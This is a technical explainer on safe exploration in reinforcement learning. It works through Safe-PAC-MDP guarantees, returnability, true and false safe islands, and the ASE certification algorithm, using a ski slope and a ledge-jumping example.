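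The safe-optimal policy (Definition 6) has the highest value among policies that use only returnable pairs. A pair counts as returnable if the environment makes it so, whether or not the agent has proved it. Suppose the ski area also has a forest run that always ends at the foot of the lift and has a reward of 0.8. The run is returnable from the first day, so the safe-optimal policy uses it and has a value of about 4.2 from the top. A skier who never discovers this and keeps to the marked run falls short by about 1.6 on every visit to the top. An agent therefore cannot meet the standard by staying where it started, unless there is nothing much better to find.

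### Safe-PAC-MDP

Write V_safe(s) for the value of the safe-optimal policy from state s. An algorithm L is Safe-PAC-MDP (Definition 3) if, for any ε and δ, the following two conditions both hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- the agent never takes a dangerous action, at any step of the run;
- the number of steps on which V^L(h_t) < V_safe(s_t) − ε is at most a polynomial in the relevant quantities.

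V^L(h_t) means the same as in PAC-MDP. The relevant quantities must include 1/τ, where τ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, because rarer outcomes take more tries to rule out.

The inequality in Definition 3 is misprinted with ">" instead of "<". Taken literally, it limits the number of good steps, so a skier who matched the safe-optimal policy at every step would fail. The intended direction is clear from the standard definition of PAC-MDP in *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012), which uses "<". That paper also calls an algorithm "efficient" PAC-MDP only if its computing time per step is polynomial too. Safe-PAC-MDP limits the number of poor steps but not the computing time.

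### How to check a published claim

Four questions help in reading any claim that an agent is safe and near-optimal:

1. At which steps is the agent safe? *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "zero constraint violation" in its subtitle, but its proof guarantees this only after an initial estimation phase. Before that, the agent may violate its constraints in every episode, although the total does not grow with the length of the run. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers the probability that a whole trajectory of K steps is safe. If that probability is 95 per cent and the agent runs 20 independent trajectories, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure.
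2. With what probability? A 5 per cent risk per run may be acceptable for one robot in a laboratory. If 100 robots each run independently with that risk, an accident somewhere is more than 99 per cent likely.
3. Against which policy? It could be the best policy of any kind, the best safe policy, the best returnable policy, or the best policy within the states the agent happens to have certified.
4. From which state? Wachi and colleagues measure value from the start of an episode, so a policy that breaks the machine loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. Safe-PAC-MDP measures it from the current state, as PAC-MDP does.

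With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover of Murali and colleagues is safe at every step from the start, and after a finite exploration phase its value from the current state is within ε of that of the best policy "restricted to the safe space". This guarantee answers all four questions, but it relies on assumptions that Roderick and colleagues had criticized in earlier work. Each move must lead to a known state, and safety and reward must vary smoothly across the terrain, with a known limit on how fast they change.

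The tolerance ε is also large. In the theorem, ε is 2β̄/(1 − γ), where β̄ is a target for the uncertainty and must be larger than the smoothness limit times the width over which the rover averages its measurements. In the experiments, the smoothness limit is 0.08, the width is 1 and γ is 0.99, so ε must be more than 16. That is equivalent to losing a reward of 0.16 at every step forever, compared with the average of about 0.98 per step that the learnt policy earned on the Martian terrain.

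The answer to the third question is less secure than it looks. The proof compares the rover's policy with the best policy over all safe, reachable states, but the rover chooses only among states it has certified. The comparison holds only if that best policy also stays within certified states. To certify a new state, the rover needs a neighbouring state that is safe by a clear margin, so it may never certify a narrow, barely safe passage or anything beyond it. The experiment does not show how much safe terrain the rover missed, because Murali and colleagues report 1,979 certified states on a 40 × 40 grid, which has only 1,600 states.

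## Why a safe region with no proven exit defeats the claim

In an appendix, Roderick and colleagues call a safe region a true safe island if it has no safe way back, and a false safe island if a safe way back exists but the agent has not yet proved it safe. The valley with the unproven track back to the lift is a false safe island.

True and false safe islands can look identical from inside, but they differ under PAC-MDP because the criterion compares the agent with the best safe policy from its current state. On a true safe island, even that policy has to stay, so an agent that stays makes no error, however much reward it lost by coming. On a false safe island, the best safe policy leaves and may earn far more elsewhere. An agent that stays because it can't prove the exit safe falls short of that policy, and if nothing on the island can help it find a proof, no polynomial can bound the number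 of poor steps.

The appendix uses "safe-optimal policy" somewhat loosely. Definition 6 restricts that policy to returnable pairs, and a true safe island contains none, so the definition gives no value to compare with the agent's. For true safe islands, the term has to mean the best policy among those that never take a dangerous action. On a false safe island, Definition 6 does give a value, and the agent falls short of it.

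### The ledge example

In this example, an agent starts at home and can cross to an island. From the island, it can try to jump to a far side, where working earns a high reward. The agent knows every outcome except where it lands if it misses the jump, which is back on the island in world A and in a pit in world B. The numbers are arbitrary, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) | Reward |
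|---|---|---|---|
| Home | stay | home (1) | 0.1 |
| Home | cross | island (1) | 0 |
| Home | go to the practice ledge | practice ledge (1) | 0 |
| Island | stay | island (1) | 0.2 |
| Island | jump, in world A | far side (0.8), island (0.2) | 0 |
| Island | jump, in world B | far side (0.8), pit (0.2) | 0 |
| Far side | work | far side (1) | 1 |
| Far side | go home | home (1) | 0 |
| Pit | anything | pit (1) | −1 |

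The practice ledge has a net under it, so a missed jump does no harm. Practice jumps behave like real ones, so the agent can learn from a miss where a real miss would end. Every reward there is 0, and the agent can walk home at any time.

Working on the far side forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Let V be the value of jumping from the island until a jump succeeds and then working, in world A. Then V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), which gives V = 7.2/0.82, or about 8.78. In world B, the jump can end in the pit, where every action is dangerous, so a safe agent on the island can only stay.

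| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 1 | 1 |
| Staying on the island | 2 | 2 |
| Best safe value on the island | 8.78 | 2 |
| Crossing, then doing the best that safety allows | 7.90 | 1.8 |

In world A the jump is returnable, because the agent can repeat it until it lands on the far side and then go home. The island is therefore a false safe island in world A as long as the agent lacks a proof. In world B it is a true safe island, and an agent on the island cannot tell which of the two kinds it is on.

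### A proof with two worlds

Roderick and colleagues make their argument in words. The following proof for the ledge example is not in their paper, but it uses their definition of Safe-PAC-MDP. We take any algorithm that crosses to the island without having practised and run it in both worlds.

1. Until the first jump, the agent observes exactly the same things in both worlds. Its choices can depend only on its observations and on chance, so it has the same probability q of ever jumping in either world.
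2. In world B, the first jump ends in the pit with probability 0.2. The agent therefore takes a dangerous action with probability at least 0.2q. Safe-PAC-MDP allows this probability to be at most δ, so q is at most 5δ.
3. The same limit on q holds in world A, where jumping is harmless. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, the agent stays on the island for ever.
4. On those runs it takes infinitely many poor steps, because staying is worth 2 and the best safe policy is worth 8.78.

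V^L, the agent's expected value, includes reward from jumps it may still make. But on a run where the agent never jumps, the probability that it will still jump, given its history, must shrink to zero by Lévy's zero-one law. Its expected value therefore approaches 2, and from some point on every step is poor for any ε up to 1, the range Definition 3 allows.

Safe-PAC-MDP lets the agent exceed its limit on poor steps with probability at most δ. Here the probability is at least 1 − 5δ, which is larger than δ whenever δ is below 1/6. The definition must hold for every δ, so the algorithm does not meet it. A stricter safety requirement, meaning a smaller δ, makes the failure more likely. In world A, the agent stays on the island for ever in at least 75 per cent of runs when δ = 0.05, and in at least 95 per cent when δ = 0.01.

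The proof also covers algorithms that only sometimes cross unprepared. If an algorithm does so with probability c, then in world A it crosses and never jumps with probability at least c − 5δ. An algorithm that meets the standard must therefore have c no greater than 6δ. At δ = 0.01, it can cross unprepared in at most 6 per cent of runs.

Jumping very rarely does not solve this problem, because the limit on accidents covers the whole run, and an agent with any fixed nonzero chance of jumping at each step will eventually jump.

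The result depends on how dangerous the exit is. If a jump in world B led to the pit with probability p instead of 0.2, the limit on q would be δ/p, and the proof would work for δ below p/(1 + p). With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the agent could jump five times with a total risk of about 4.9 per cent. A designer with a fixed tolerance who knows that the exit is no more dangerous than this may let the agent try it, but an algorithm that has to work for every δ cannot rely on this approach.

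### Earlier examples of the same difficulty

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses a pair of environments much like "Heaven or Hell" to show that every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

PAC-MDP does not penalize an agent for falling into such traps, so an agent can satisfy it in both environments. The ledge example shows that adding a safety requirement brings the impossibility back, even though the agent always has a safe action.

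To be useful, a proof that the agent can return has to identify a particular route back. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which knowing that a way back exists does not help. The agent can leave its start state for another state, and the way back runs through one of two places, each equally likely to be the right one. The agent knows for certain that a return policy exists, but it does not know which policy that is, so any single route it chooses is right only half the time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore consider it unsafe to set out.

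### Why ordinary PAC-MDP agents need no exit rule

Roderick and colleagues' appendix discusses only agents that must stay safe, although they write that it explains why traditional PAC-MDP algorithms can do without returnability. The rest of the explanation comes from the R-MAX proof, which relies on the agent eventually trying an unknown state-action pair whenever it is not acting near-optimally. Strehl and colleagues call this an "escape event".

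On the island, R-MAX values the untried jump at 10 and staying at 2, so it jumps. In world A it soon reaches the far side. In world B it may fall into the pit, but it takes no more poor steps after that, like the agent that broke its machine. The count of poor steps stops growing in both worlds, without the agent needing to know anything about the exit beforehand.

The proof by Strehl and colleagues assumes a greedy algorithm, meaning one that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. A safe agent violates this condition. On the island, it may have the same optimistic estimate of the jump as a greedy agent, but it stays anyway. It then earns 2 instead of the 8.78 available in world A, and has no chance of an escape event. The proof requires that an agent always be either acting near-optimally or about to learn something, and this agent is doing neither.

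An ordinary agent that knew it was in world B would still jump, because one jump there is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) = 5.4, while staying is worth 2. By the ordinary standard with ε = 1, refusing to jump is therefore an error in both worlds, even though the jump in world B has a one in five chance of disaster.

### Safety needs a closed set, near-optimality needs a way back

Roderick and colleagues say in their main text that an agent must establish a return path to show the safety of an action at the edge of its safe set. This is too strong if "safety" has the meaning given in their Definition 4. The state-action pair for staying on the island is a closed set by itself and contains no dangerous action, so it is a safe set. An agent that crosses and stays there will never have an accident in either world. The claim is correct only if "safety" means belonging to the returnable safe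 set. Their appendix gives the better reason for requiring a return path, which is near-optimality.

A designer who cares only about accidents can therefore drop the return check, as long as the agent stays within a closed set of harmless actions, but the agent loses reward. A long record without accidents is also no evidence that an agent checks its exits, since an agent stuck in a safe region would have the same record.

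Other methods require a way back for somewhat different reasons. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, the purpose is to keep the agent out of states with no safe action. The method finds the states from which the agent can return to the safe set in one step through safe states, then in two steps, and so on. A state that passes this test always has a safe next action, but the test is stricter than that purpose alone requires. The island would fail it in world B, even though staying there is safe.

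Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, study a robot that knows the probabilities of its movements but not which states are safe. Their starting set only has to be closed, meaning that the robot can always take an action that keeps it safe. Any state they add must also have a guaranteed route back to the starting set through safe states, so that the robot "does not get stuck" and can continue exploring. The robot's goal is to reach a target, and they do not count poor steps, but a robot trapped in a safe region would still fail if the target were outside it.

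### Why refusing to cross is not enough

The agent could avoid the mistake of crossing unprepared by never crossing. In world B it loses nothing by the returnable standard, since the safe-optimal policy also stays at home. In world A, staying at home is worth 1 and the safe-optimal policy is worth 7.90, so the agent takes poor steps forever at home instead of on the island.

Without the practice ledge, the agent can learn where a missed jump ends only by jumping from the island, and safety in world B still limits its probability of ever doing so to 5δ. As long as it doesn't jump, it earns at most 0.2 per step, so its value is at most 2. In world A the best safe value is 7.90 at home and 8.78 on the island. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, the agent therefore takes infinitely many poor steps, wherever it spends its time. So no algorithm can be Safe-PAC-MDP in both worlds without the ledge.

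The rule about exits is thus necessary here but not sufficient, because the agent also needs evidence it can use to prove an exit safe. Roderick and colleagues explicitly assume that whenever a returnable action lies at the edge of the agent's certified set, that set contains state-action pairs that behave much like those on the way back. They admit that this might seem stringent, but argue that without it the agent might become unable to expand its safe set and would then act badly forever. The ledge example supports their view that some source of evidence is needed, but it does not show that their assumption is the weakest that would suffice.

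Fruit and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in a setting without danger. They considered letting their agent plan only with states it had already visited, but rejected this because the agent could get stuck in one part of the reachable states and miss better ones elsewhere, so its regret could grow linearly with time. Their algorithm, TUCRL, avoids this by reconsidering transitions it had ruled out, but an agent facing a possible pit can't safely find out whether a transition leads there by trying it.

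When the practice ledge is there, the outcome depends on whether the agent practises before it crosses. At home it can collect evidence about the jump. After crossing, it needs that evidence even more but can no longer collect it. Suppose practice takes 1,000 steps. In world A, about 1,000 steps are poor because the agent earns nothing while it practises, but it can then cross, jump and work. An agent that crosses first may avoid those 1,000 poor steps but take an unlimited number of poor steps on the island. In world B, practice shows that a missed jump leads to a fall, so the agent goes home and stays there.

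### When the agent can enter before proving the exit

Roderick and colleagues say it is "necessary" to establish that a state-action pair is returnable before adding it to the safe set. Their argument contains an exception for an island that is "rich enough with analogous states". The agent could cross to such an island first, then use those states to prove the exit safe. The researchers do not pursue this, remarking that a tiny island may well lack such states.

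Their agent could sometimes take advantage of the exception. It starts with information about which pairs resemble each other across the whole environment, so it could check from home whether the island contains a counterpart to the jump. It would also have to know that it could reach and use that counterpart safely. A more permissive rule would let the agent enter if it has proved the exit safe or established that it can safely find out about the exit once inside. This rule is consistent with the two-world proof, which assumes that nothing on the island except the jump itself reveals where a missed jump ends.

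An unproven exit also doesn't defeat the claim if the rewards on the island are high enough. The agent knows the rewards and that none exceeds 1, so no policy can be worth more than 10. If staying on the island gave a reward of 0.9 per step, it would be worth 9. With ε = 1, the agent could then stay forever without taking a poor step, whatever lay beyond the exit. At 0.2 per step, staying is worth only 2, so the agent can't be sure of this.

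Outside intervention changes the problem more fundamentally. Plaut and colleagues propose letting the agent ask a mentor about the jump, so it does not need to find the evidence itself. An agent also won't be stuck forever if someone regularly carries it home.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on how much such resets matter. It compares learning methods in simulated environments with a trap that becomes harder and harder to escape. As escape gets harder, every method without resets, including those designed for safety, ends up in the trap more often, while agents with resets keep learning. Several of the methods without resets learn a policy for returning to the start. This works while the agent can easily undo its moves, but fails once the trap's pull exceeds the agent's maximum force.

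These traps have no exit, so the experiment does not test what happens on a false safe island. It does show the weakness of learning a way back without proving before entry that one exists. The benchmark's results also suggest that success in training with resets is a poor predictor of how an agent will do without them.

### What the returnable standard gives up

In world B, crossing to the island and staying there is worth 1.8, and staying at home is worth 1. Both are safe, but the safe-optimal policy of Definition 6 stays at home because the island has no safe way back. An agent that does the same counts as optimal while earning half as much per step as it would on the island.

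The loss can be much larger. If staying on the island gave a reward of 1 per step, crossing would be worth 9, yet an agent that got 1 at home would still meet the standard. A rover that must return to its base loses nothing under this standard. But if a lander's best option is to settle permanently at a rich site, the comparison excludes the policy its designer would want.

Roderick and colleagues considered a standard that allows one-way trips but decided against it because of the work it would require. Under that standard, an agent might have to enter a true safe island to be near-optimal while still keeping out of false ones, so it would have to tell them apart before entering. One safe route back shows that an island is false, but to show that it is true, the agent has to rule out every possible route. They conclude that an agent could do this in theory by examining every island and all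 its return paths, but that determining the safety of every state-action pair may take too much work in practice. Their definition excludes such islands, so the agent only has to look for return routes from the edge of its certified set.

In the ledge example, the check would be easy. The island has one exit, and a single missed practice jump that ends in the net is enough to show that the exit is unsafe. On an island with thirty possible exits, the agent would need evidence about all thirty, and about what lies beyond any that turn out to be safe at first. Collecting that evidence is the hard part, because once the agent knows where each action can lead, it can find the safe return routes with a simple search.

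A standard that allows one-way trips would also need a stronger assumption about the available evidence. The similarity assumption of Roderick and colleagues guarantees evidence only about returnable actions. In world B, neither crossing nor staying on the island is returnable, so the assumption does not ensure that an agent could learn from home that the island is safe to live on. The agent in the ledge example knows this from the start, but an agent that did not could fall short of the best one-way policy forever, however long it practised.

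## How to prove a return route before leaving

An agent that practises at home can collect evidence about the jump, but it needs a rule for turning that evidence into a proof about a place it has never visited. Roderick and colleagues' algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), provides one. ASE keeps a certified set of state-action pairs, which begins as the initial safe set and grows whenever the agent proves that more pairs are safe and returnable. To prove this, the agent uses its experience with a similar action to estimate where an untried action leads, works out exactly which next states are possible, and checks that it can return from each of them.

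### Borrowing evidence from a similar action

Roderick and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tightrope walker who must cross between two tall buildings and first practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. Each state records which rope the walker is on and the position x along it. A step changes x the same way on both ropes, so what the walker learns on the practice rope also holds for the real one.

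The designer gives the agent this knowledge in advance, in two parts. The analogy function α matches the next states of one action with those of another. In the ledge example, it matches the far side with the pad where a successful practice jump lands, the island with the practice ledge, and the pit with the net. The distance Δ limits how differently the two actions behave after this matching. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and let (s̃, ã) be the practice pair. Then

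Σ | T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′)) | ≤ Δ

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Suppose a practice jump misses 20 per cent of the time and a real one 22.5 per cent. The probabilities of landing differ by 0.025 and so do those of missing, which gives a distance of 0.05. Without α, even two identical jumps would be at the maximum distance of 2, because a real jump never ends on the practice pad.

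ASE copies the estimated probabilities of the practice pair, renames the next states, and adds Δ to the width of the confidence interval. This is valid because the practice estimate is within the original width of the true practice probabilities, which are within Δ of the real pair's probabilities. If practice has reduced the width to 0.04 and Δ is 0.05, the agent's estimate for the real jump is within a total of 0.09 of the true probabilities, even though it has never tried the jump.

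For every pair, ASE keeps the narrowest interval available, whether from the pair's own data or from an analogue. It borrows from only one pair at a time, so 250 tries on each of ten identical practice ledges count as 250, not 2,500. An implementation must add the distance between the two pairs to the width of the borrowed interval. Otherwise, an untried jump could inherit the narrow interval of an unrelated action that the agent has tried often.

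Distances also let the designer express degrees of similarity. Roderick and colleagues decided against grouping interchangeable states because such groups cannot represent a similarity that fades gradually with distance. But all the distances in their experiments are 0 or 1, and an analogue at distance 1 is too different to certify anything, so the experiments do not show how well approximate analogies work.

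### Which next states are possible

As on the ski slope, the agent can rule out an outcome only with the help of τ, the known minimum for every non-zero transition probability. ASE considers the support of a pair known once its interval, including any distance, is narrower than τ/2. The proof compares a next state of the real action with its counterpart in practice:

- If the real action cannot lead to that state, the practice action leads to the counterpart with a probability of at most Δ, which is below τ/2. A probability that small must be zero, so the agent never sees the counterpart in practice.
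- If the real action can lead to that state, it does so with a probability of at least τ. The counterpart's probability is then above τ/2, so it must also be at least τ. The practice estimate is off by less than τ/2 and therefore cannot be zero, which means that the agent has seen the counterpart at least once.

As long as the intervals contain the true probabilities, the outcomes the agent has seen are exactly the possible outcomes of the real action.

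### How much practice a proof takes

The ledge example has seven states, counting the landing pad and the net. If the accepted chance of error is 0.001 per interval, the formula used for the ski slope gives a width of

√( 2 [ln(2⁷ − 2) − ln 0.001] / n ) ≈ √(23.5 / n)

after n tries. The third column of the table shows how many practice jumps ASE needs before the interval for the real jump is narrower than τ/2. The last column shows how many the agent needs to have seen every possible outcome at least once, with the same chance of error.

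| τ | Distance to the practice jump | Tries under ASE's rule | Tries to see every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | about 2,350 | 39 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 (τ/4) | about 9,400 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 (τ/4) | about 3.8 million | 881 |

A distance of τ/4 uses up half the permitted width, so the agent has to practice until the remaining width is down to τ/4, which takes four times as many tries. The number of tries grows with 1/τ², so reducing τ from 0.2 to 0.01 multiplies it by 400.

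The numbers in the last column are much smaller because they come from a simpler calculation. The chance of missing one particular outcome of probability 0.2 in n tries is 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 0.001 after 31 tries. At τ = 0.2 a pair can have at most five possible outcomes, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 5 × 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 0.001 after 39 tries. The distance doesn't affect these numbers, because any analogue closer than τ has the same possible outcomes, after matching, and each still has a probability of at least τ.

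*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses the single-outcome count, ln δ / ln(1 − τ), to decide when an agent has sampled the actions in an end component often enough. An end component is a set of state-action pairs in which an agent can stay for ever and get from any state to any other, much like a communicating set in this report. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also learns the support before it estimates the probabilities, and reserves part of the permitted chance of error for that first step.

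ASE uses the same intervals for certification and for estimating policy values, which depend on the probabilities themselves. Its τ/2 threshold is also stricter than its proof requires. For the ski slope, 958 clean runs were enough to rule out a valley with a probability of at least 0.05, but ASE would require about 15,300, partly because of its interval formula. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, call the statistical methods of comparable algorithms "quite naive" and propose tighter ones, including some that use what is already known about the MDP.

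The table's chance of error applies to one interval. To cover a whole run, ASE divides half the total permitted error among all the intervals it will compute. With three actions per state, at most 20,000 recorded tries of each pair and a total δ of 0.05, the first two figures under ASE's rule rise to about 4,300 and 17,200.

### Why the agent needs to know τ

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove a result that seems to rule out any guarantee of this kind. They study goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens over time. They show that an algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy in every environment, from a number of samples polynomial in the usual quantities, only if the goal can be checked after a fixed number of steps. "Stay at home for the next two steps" can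 be checked this way, but "never reach the pit" cannot.

Their argument uses two environments in which the agent starts in a state with two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to a good state with probability p and the second to a bad state with probability p. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Otherwise, both actions leave the agent where it is. Until the agent has seen itself leave the starting state, it cannot tell which action is the good one. For a failure probability of δ, it needs at least

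ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. At δ = 0.05, this is 11 samples if p is 0.2 and about 2,300 if p is 0.001. There is no upper limit, because p can be as small as one likes. The bound holds even if the agent can sample any state-action pair at will, so the difficulty does not come from having to be careful.

"Never take a dangerous action" is a goal of the second kind, but an agent that starts with a safe set can achieve it by never leaving that set. The difficulty returns when the agent has to add an action whose rarest outcome might be disastrous. The reward half of Safe-PAC-MDP avoids this difficulty because a small change in the probabilities causes only a small change in discounted value, as Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023).

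A known τ removes the obstacle by excluding environments where p is less than τ. The lower bound then cannot exceed ln(2δ)/ln(1 − τ), which is roughly proportional to 1/τ. Yang and colleagues list a declared minimum probability as one way to recover a guarantee. Their theorem is therefore compatible with that of Roderick and colleagues, who restrict the environments and allow the number of poor steps to depend on 1/τ.

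Knowing τ makes the necessary number of samples finite, but it does not give the agent a safe place to collect them or ensure that the agent can travel quickly. Perez and colleagues use the minimum probability to bound how long a system can take to settle into its long-run behaviour. With seven states, a minimum of 0.2 and a 5 per cent chance of error, their worst-case bound is about 4 million steps, and it grows exponentially with the number of states. ASE's guarantee therefore also assumes that the agent can move around any communicating set in polynomial time.

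A designer may not know τ in practice, but researchers in statistical model checking, which verifies random systems by sampling their behaviour, have relied on such a number for years. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) needs no other information about the system, not even the number of states. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) calls the assumption "relatively light and realistic" compared with knowing every possible transition. The comparison is fair, but a wrong τ does more harm in safe exploration, because a model checker may report a false result while an exploring agent may act on it and fall into the pit. A designer who can list the possible next states of every action, perhaps from the mechanics of the robot, does not need τ to find the support.

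### Testing the way there and the way back

Once the agent knows the supports, certification is a search through a graph. ASE's Algorithm 2 starts with a list of candidates, which are the pairs outside the certified set that have a non-negative reward and an interval narrower than τ/2. It then applies three tests:

1. Reachability: keep only the candidates that the agent has some chance of reaching from the certified set by way of other candidates.
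2. Returnability: of these, keep only the ones from which the agent has some chance of getting back to the certified set by way of the others.
3. Closedness: remove any pair that can lead to a state where neither the certified set nor the remaining candidates offer an action. Continue until there are no more such pairs.

The algorithm repeats the whole sequence until the list stops changing, and adds whatever is left to the certified set.

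The returnability test checks only that the agent has some chance of getting back, but together with the closedness test it establishes the certainty that the definition of a returnable pair requires. Suppose the agent cannot leave a finite set and, from every state in it, has a probability of at least p > 0 of getting back within H steps. Then the chance that it is still away after kH steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) uses a similar argument to show that a policy reaches a target with probability 1. It bounds the length of the shortest path and the chance of following it, then counts repeated attempts.

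In the ledge example, the starting safe set consists of staying at home, going to the practice ledge and everything the agent can do there. We assume the agent can also climb down into the net on purpose, so the set is communicating even in world A, where a missed jump never ends in the net. The agent knows every outcome except that of a missed jump. The table shows which pairs are left after each test.

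| Stage | Before practice | After practice, world A | After practice, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | cross, stay on island, work, go home | cross, stay on island, jump, work, go home | cross, stay on island, jump, work, go home |
| Reachability | cross, stay on island | all five | all five |
| Returnability | none | all five | all five |
| Closedness | none | all five | cross, stay on island, work, go home |
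| Reachability, second round | none | all five | cross, stay on island |
| Returnability, second round | none | all five | none |

Before practice, the jump's interval is too wide for it to be a candidate, so the agent cannot reach the far side. The only remaining candidates are crossing and staying on the island. Neither leads back to the certified set, so both fail the returnability test and the agent remains at home.

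These two pairs pass the closedness test, so a rule that checked only for danger and closedness would certify both. An agent planning with its certified pairs would then cross immediately, because the island gives more reward than home. In world A, it would end up on a false safe island.

After enough practice in world A, the agent knows that a jump ends either on the far side or back on the island. Crossing leads to a place where the agent can jump, jumping can lead to the far side, and going home from there leads to the certified set. The agent certifies this whole route at once, together with staying on the island and working on the far side.

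In world B, the jump passes the returnability test because it has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the far side, which leads home. It fails the closedness test because it can also lead to the pit, where every action is dangerous. Crossing and staying on the island pass that test, since they form a closed set without the jump. If the algorithm stopped after one round, it would certify them even though it had just removed the only way back. In the second round, the agent can no longer reach the far side, and nothing on the island leads home.

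Roderick and colleagues also show that Algorithm 2 is not needlessly cautious. If a pair at the edge of the certified set has a safe return route, and the intervals of all the pairs on that route are narrow enough, the algorithm adds the whole route. Without this property, an agent could have all the evidence it needed and still not leave the certified set. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the slow part is gathering the experience needed to narrow the intervals.

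### Every return route needs an analogue

Algorithm 2 can certify a route only if the agent can learn about each step of it. Assumption 5 of Roderick and colleagues guarantees this. For any safe set that contains the starting safe set, and any returnable pair at its edge, there must be a safe return route on which every pair outside the set has an analogue inside it at most τ/4 away. This leaves at least another τ/4 for the width of the analogue's own interval.

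The route in world A satisfies the assumption. Practising the jump gives evidence about the real jump, going to the practice ledge resembles crossing to the island, and walking home from the landing pad resembles going home from the far side.

The assumption becomes harder to satisfy as τ shrinks. At τ = 0.01, the distance can be at most 0.0025. If practice jumps miss 20 per cent of the time and real ones 20.25 per cent, the distance is 0.005. The transferred interval then never gets narrower than τ/2, however long the agent practises.

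Roderick and colleagues argue that this is not too much to require of every safe set, because the agent does not know the safe-optimal policy in advance and that policy could use any of the returnable pairs. The agent may therefore have to certify all of them to match it. They add that earlier methods of safe exploration could do without the assumption because those methods did not have to establish PAC-MDP optimality.

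The reply explains why the agent must eventually be able to certify every returnable pair, but not why suitable analogues must be available at every stage. Suppose home has paths to two islands, and the agent can practise the exit from the second island only on the first. The agent could certify the first island, practise there, and then certify the second. Assumption 5 still fails, because the starting set contains nothing resembling the second exit.

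ASE might handle this case badly. When it finds nothing to practise for the edge pairs on its planned route, it marks them as unsafe and plans without them, relying on Assumption 5 for the label to be correct. It could therefore rule out the second island before learning anything on the first. A weaker assumption would be enough for an agent that practised everything it could and reconsidered rejected pairs whenever its certified set grew. The set would only need to be able to expand in some order, with each stage supplying the evidence for the next.

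The proof that ASE avoids danger does not use Assumption 5, so if the assumption is false, the agent may miss a better policy but does not take a dangerous action as a result.

### What a failed proof looks like

ASE's guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the analogies, τ and the starting safe set are correct. The δ covers unlucky samples but not false information from the designer. In both environments Roderick and colleagues tested, the agents restricted to certified pairs never reached a dangerous state. In the first, a grid of islands, ordinary MBIE reached an average of 85 dangerous states and R-MAX about 5,000. Roderick and colleagues knew the true dynamics when they wrote the analogies, but a designer working with a real robot would not.

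**A false analogy.** The second environment is a platform game in which a jump from concrete always reaches full height, but a jump from ice does so only half the time. The true distance between the two is 1. If a designer declares it to be 0, an agent that has practised on concrete will certify a jump from an icy edge, even though that jump falls short half the time. More practice on concrete makes this worse because it narrows the interval around the wrong probabilities. The typical sign is a perfect record in practice followed by trouble in the first few real attempts.

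Harmless outcomes can sometimes show that an analogy is wrong, as when practice jumps miss 20 per cent of the time but real jumps land back on the island 50 per cent of the time. ASE selects the narrowest interval without checking whether it agrees with the pair's own data. A designer could add this check and withdraw the analogy when the two intervals do not overlap, but the check would come too late if the first real attempt ended in the pit.

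Suppose the designer overstates τ, setting it to 0.2 when a jump has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in the pit. The agent has about a 10 per cent chance of completing 2,350 practice jumps without seeing this outcome. If it does, it certifies the jump and then has a 63 per cent chance of falling within 1,000 real jumps. The failure tends to come late, after many safe jumps in both practice and real use.

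ASE's excessive sample counts give some protection in this case. An agent that stopped after 39 practice jumps would miss the rare outcome 96 per cent of the time. If a single fall occurs in 2,350 jumps, ASE treats falling as possible and does not certify the jump. The designer should also conclude that the declared τ is wrong, since an outcome with a probability of at least 0.2 would almost never occur just once in so many tries. Every other certificate that depends on τ is then in doubt. Setting τ too low is safe, but halving it quadruples the practice required.

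ASE assumes, without testing, that no transition leads out of the starting safe set, and Algorithm 2 only adds pairs to the certified set. If the net under the practice ledge has a hole, the accident happens during practice, possibly on the first missed jump, before the agent has certified anything.

ASE also needs the starting set to be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state in it to any other, so a set that is free of danger can still be unsuitable. If the agent cannot climb out of the net, a single missed practice jump in world B strands it there. It stops collecting new evidence and never gets back to the ledge. Someone watching only for accidents would miss this failure, because no accident occurs.

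## How to choose what to practise, and how many poor steps that costs

An agent can use certification to decide when it has enough evidence to leave home, but not to choose which evidence to collect. The ledge example has only one jump to practise, but an agent with thirty possible exits has to choose among them, and almost every practice step may count as a poor one. ASE bases the choice on reward. It plans the highest-reward route that its evidence has not ruled out, finds the part it cannot yet certify, and practises whatever might help to certify that part.

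### Three policies

ASE computes three policies and follows one of them at each step.

The goal policy is the one MBIE would follow, based on the most favourable probabilities the agent's confidence intervals allow. It may use uncertified pairs, but not pairs that ASE has marked unsafe. The goal route is the set of pairs the agent would use by following this policy from its start state if those probabilities were true.

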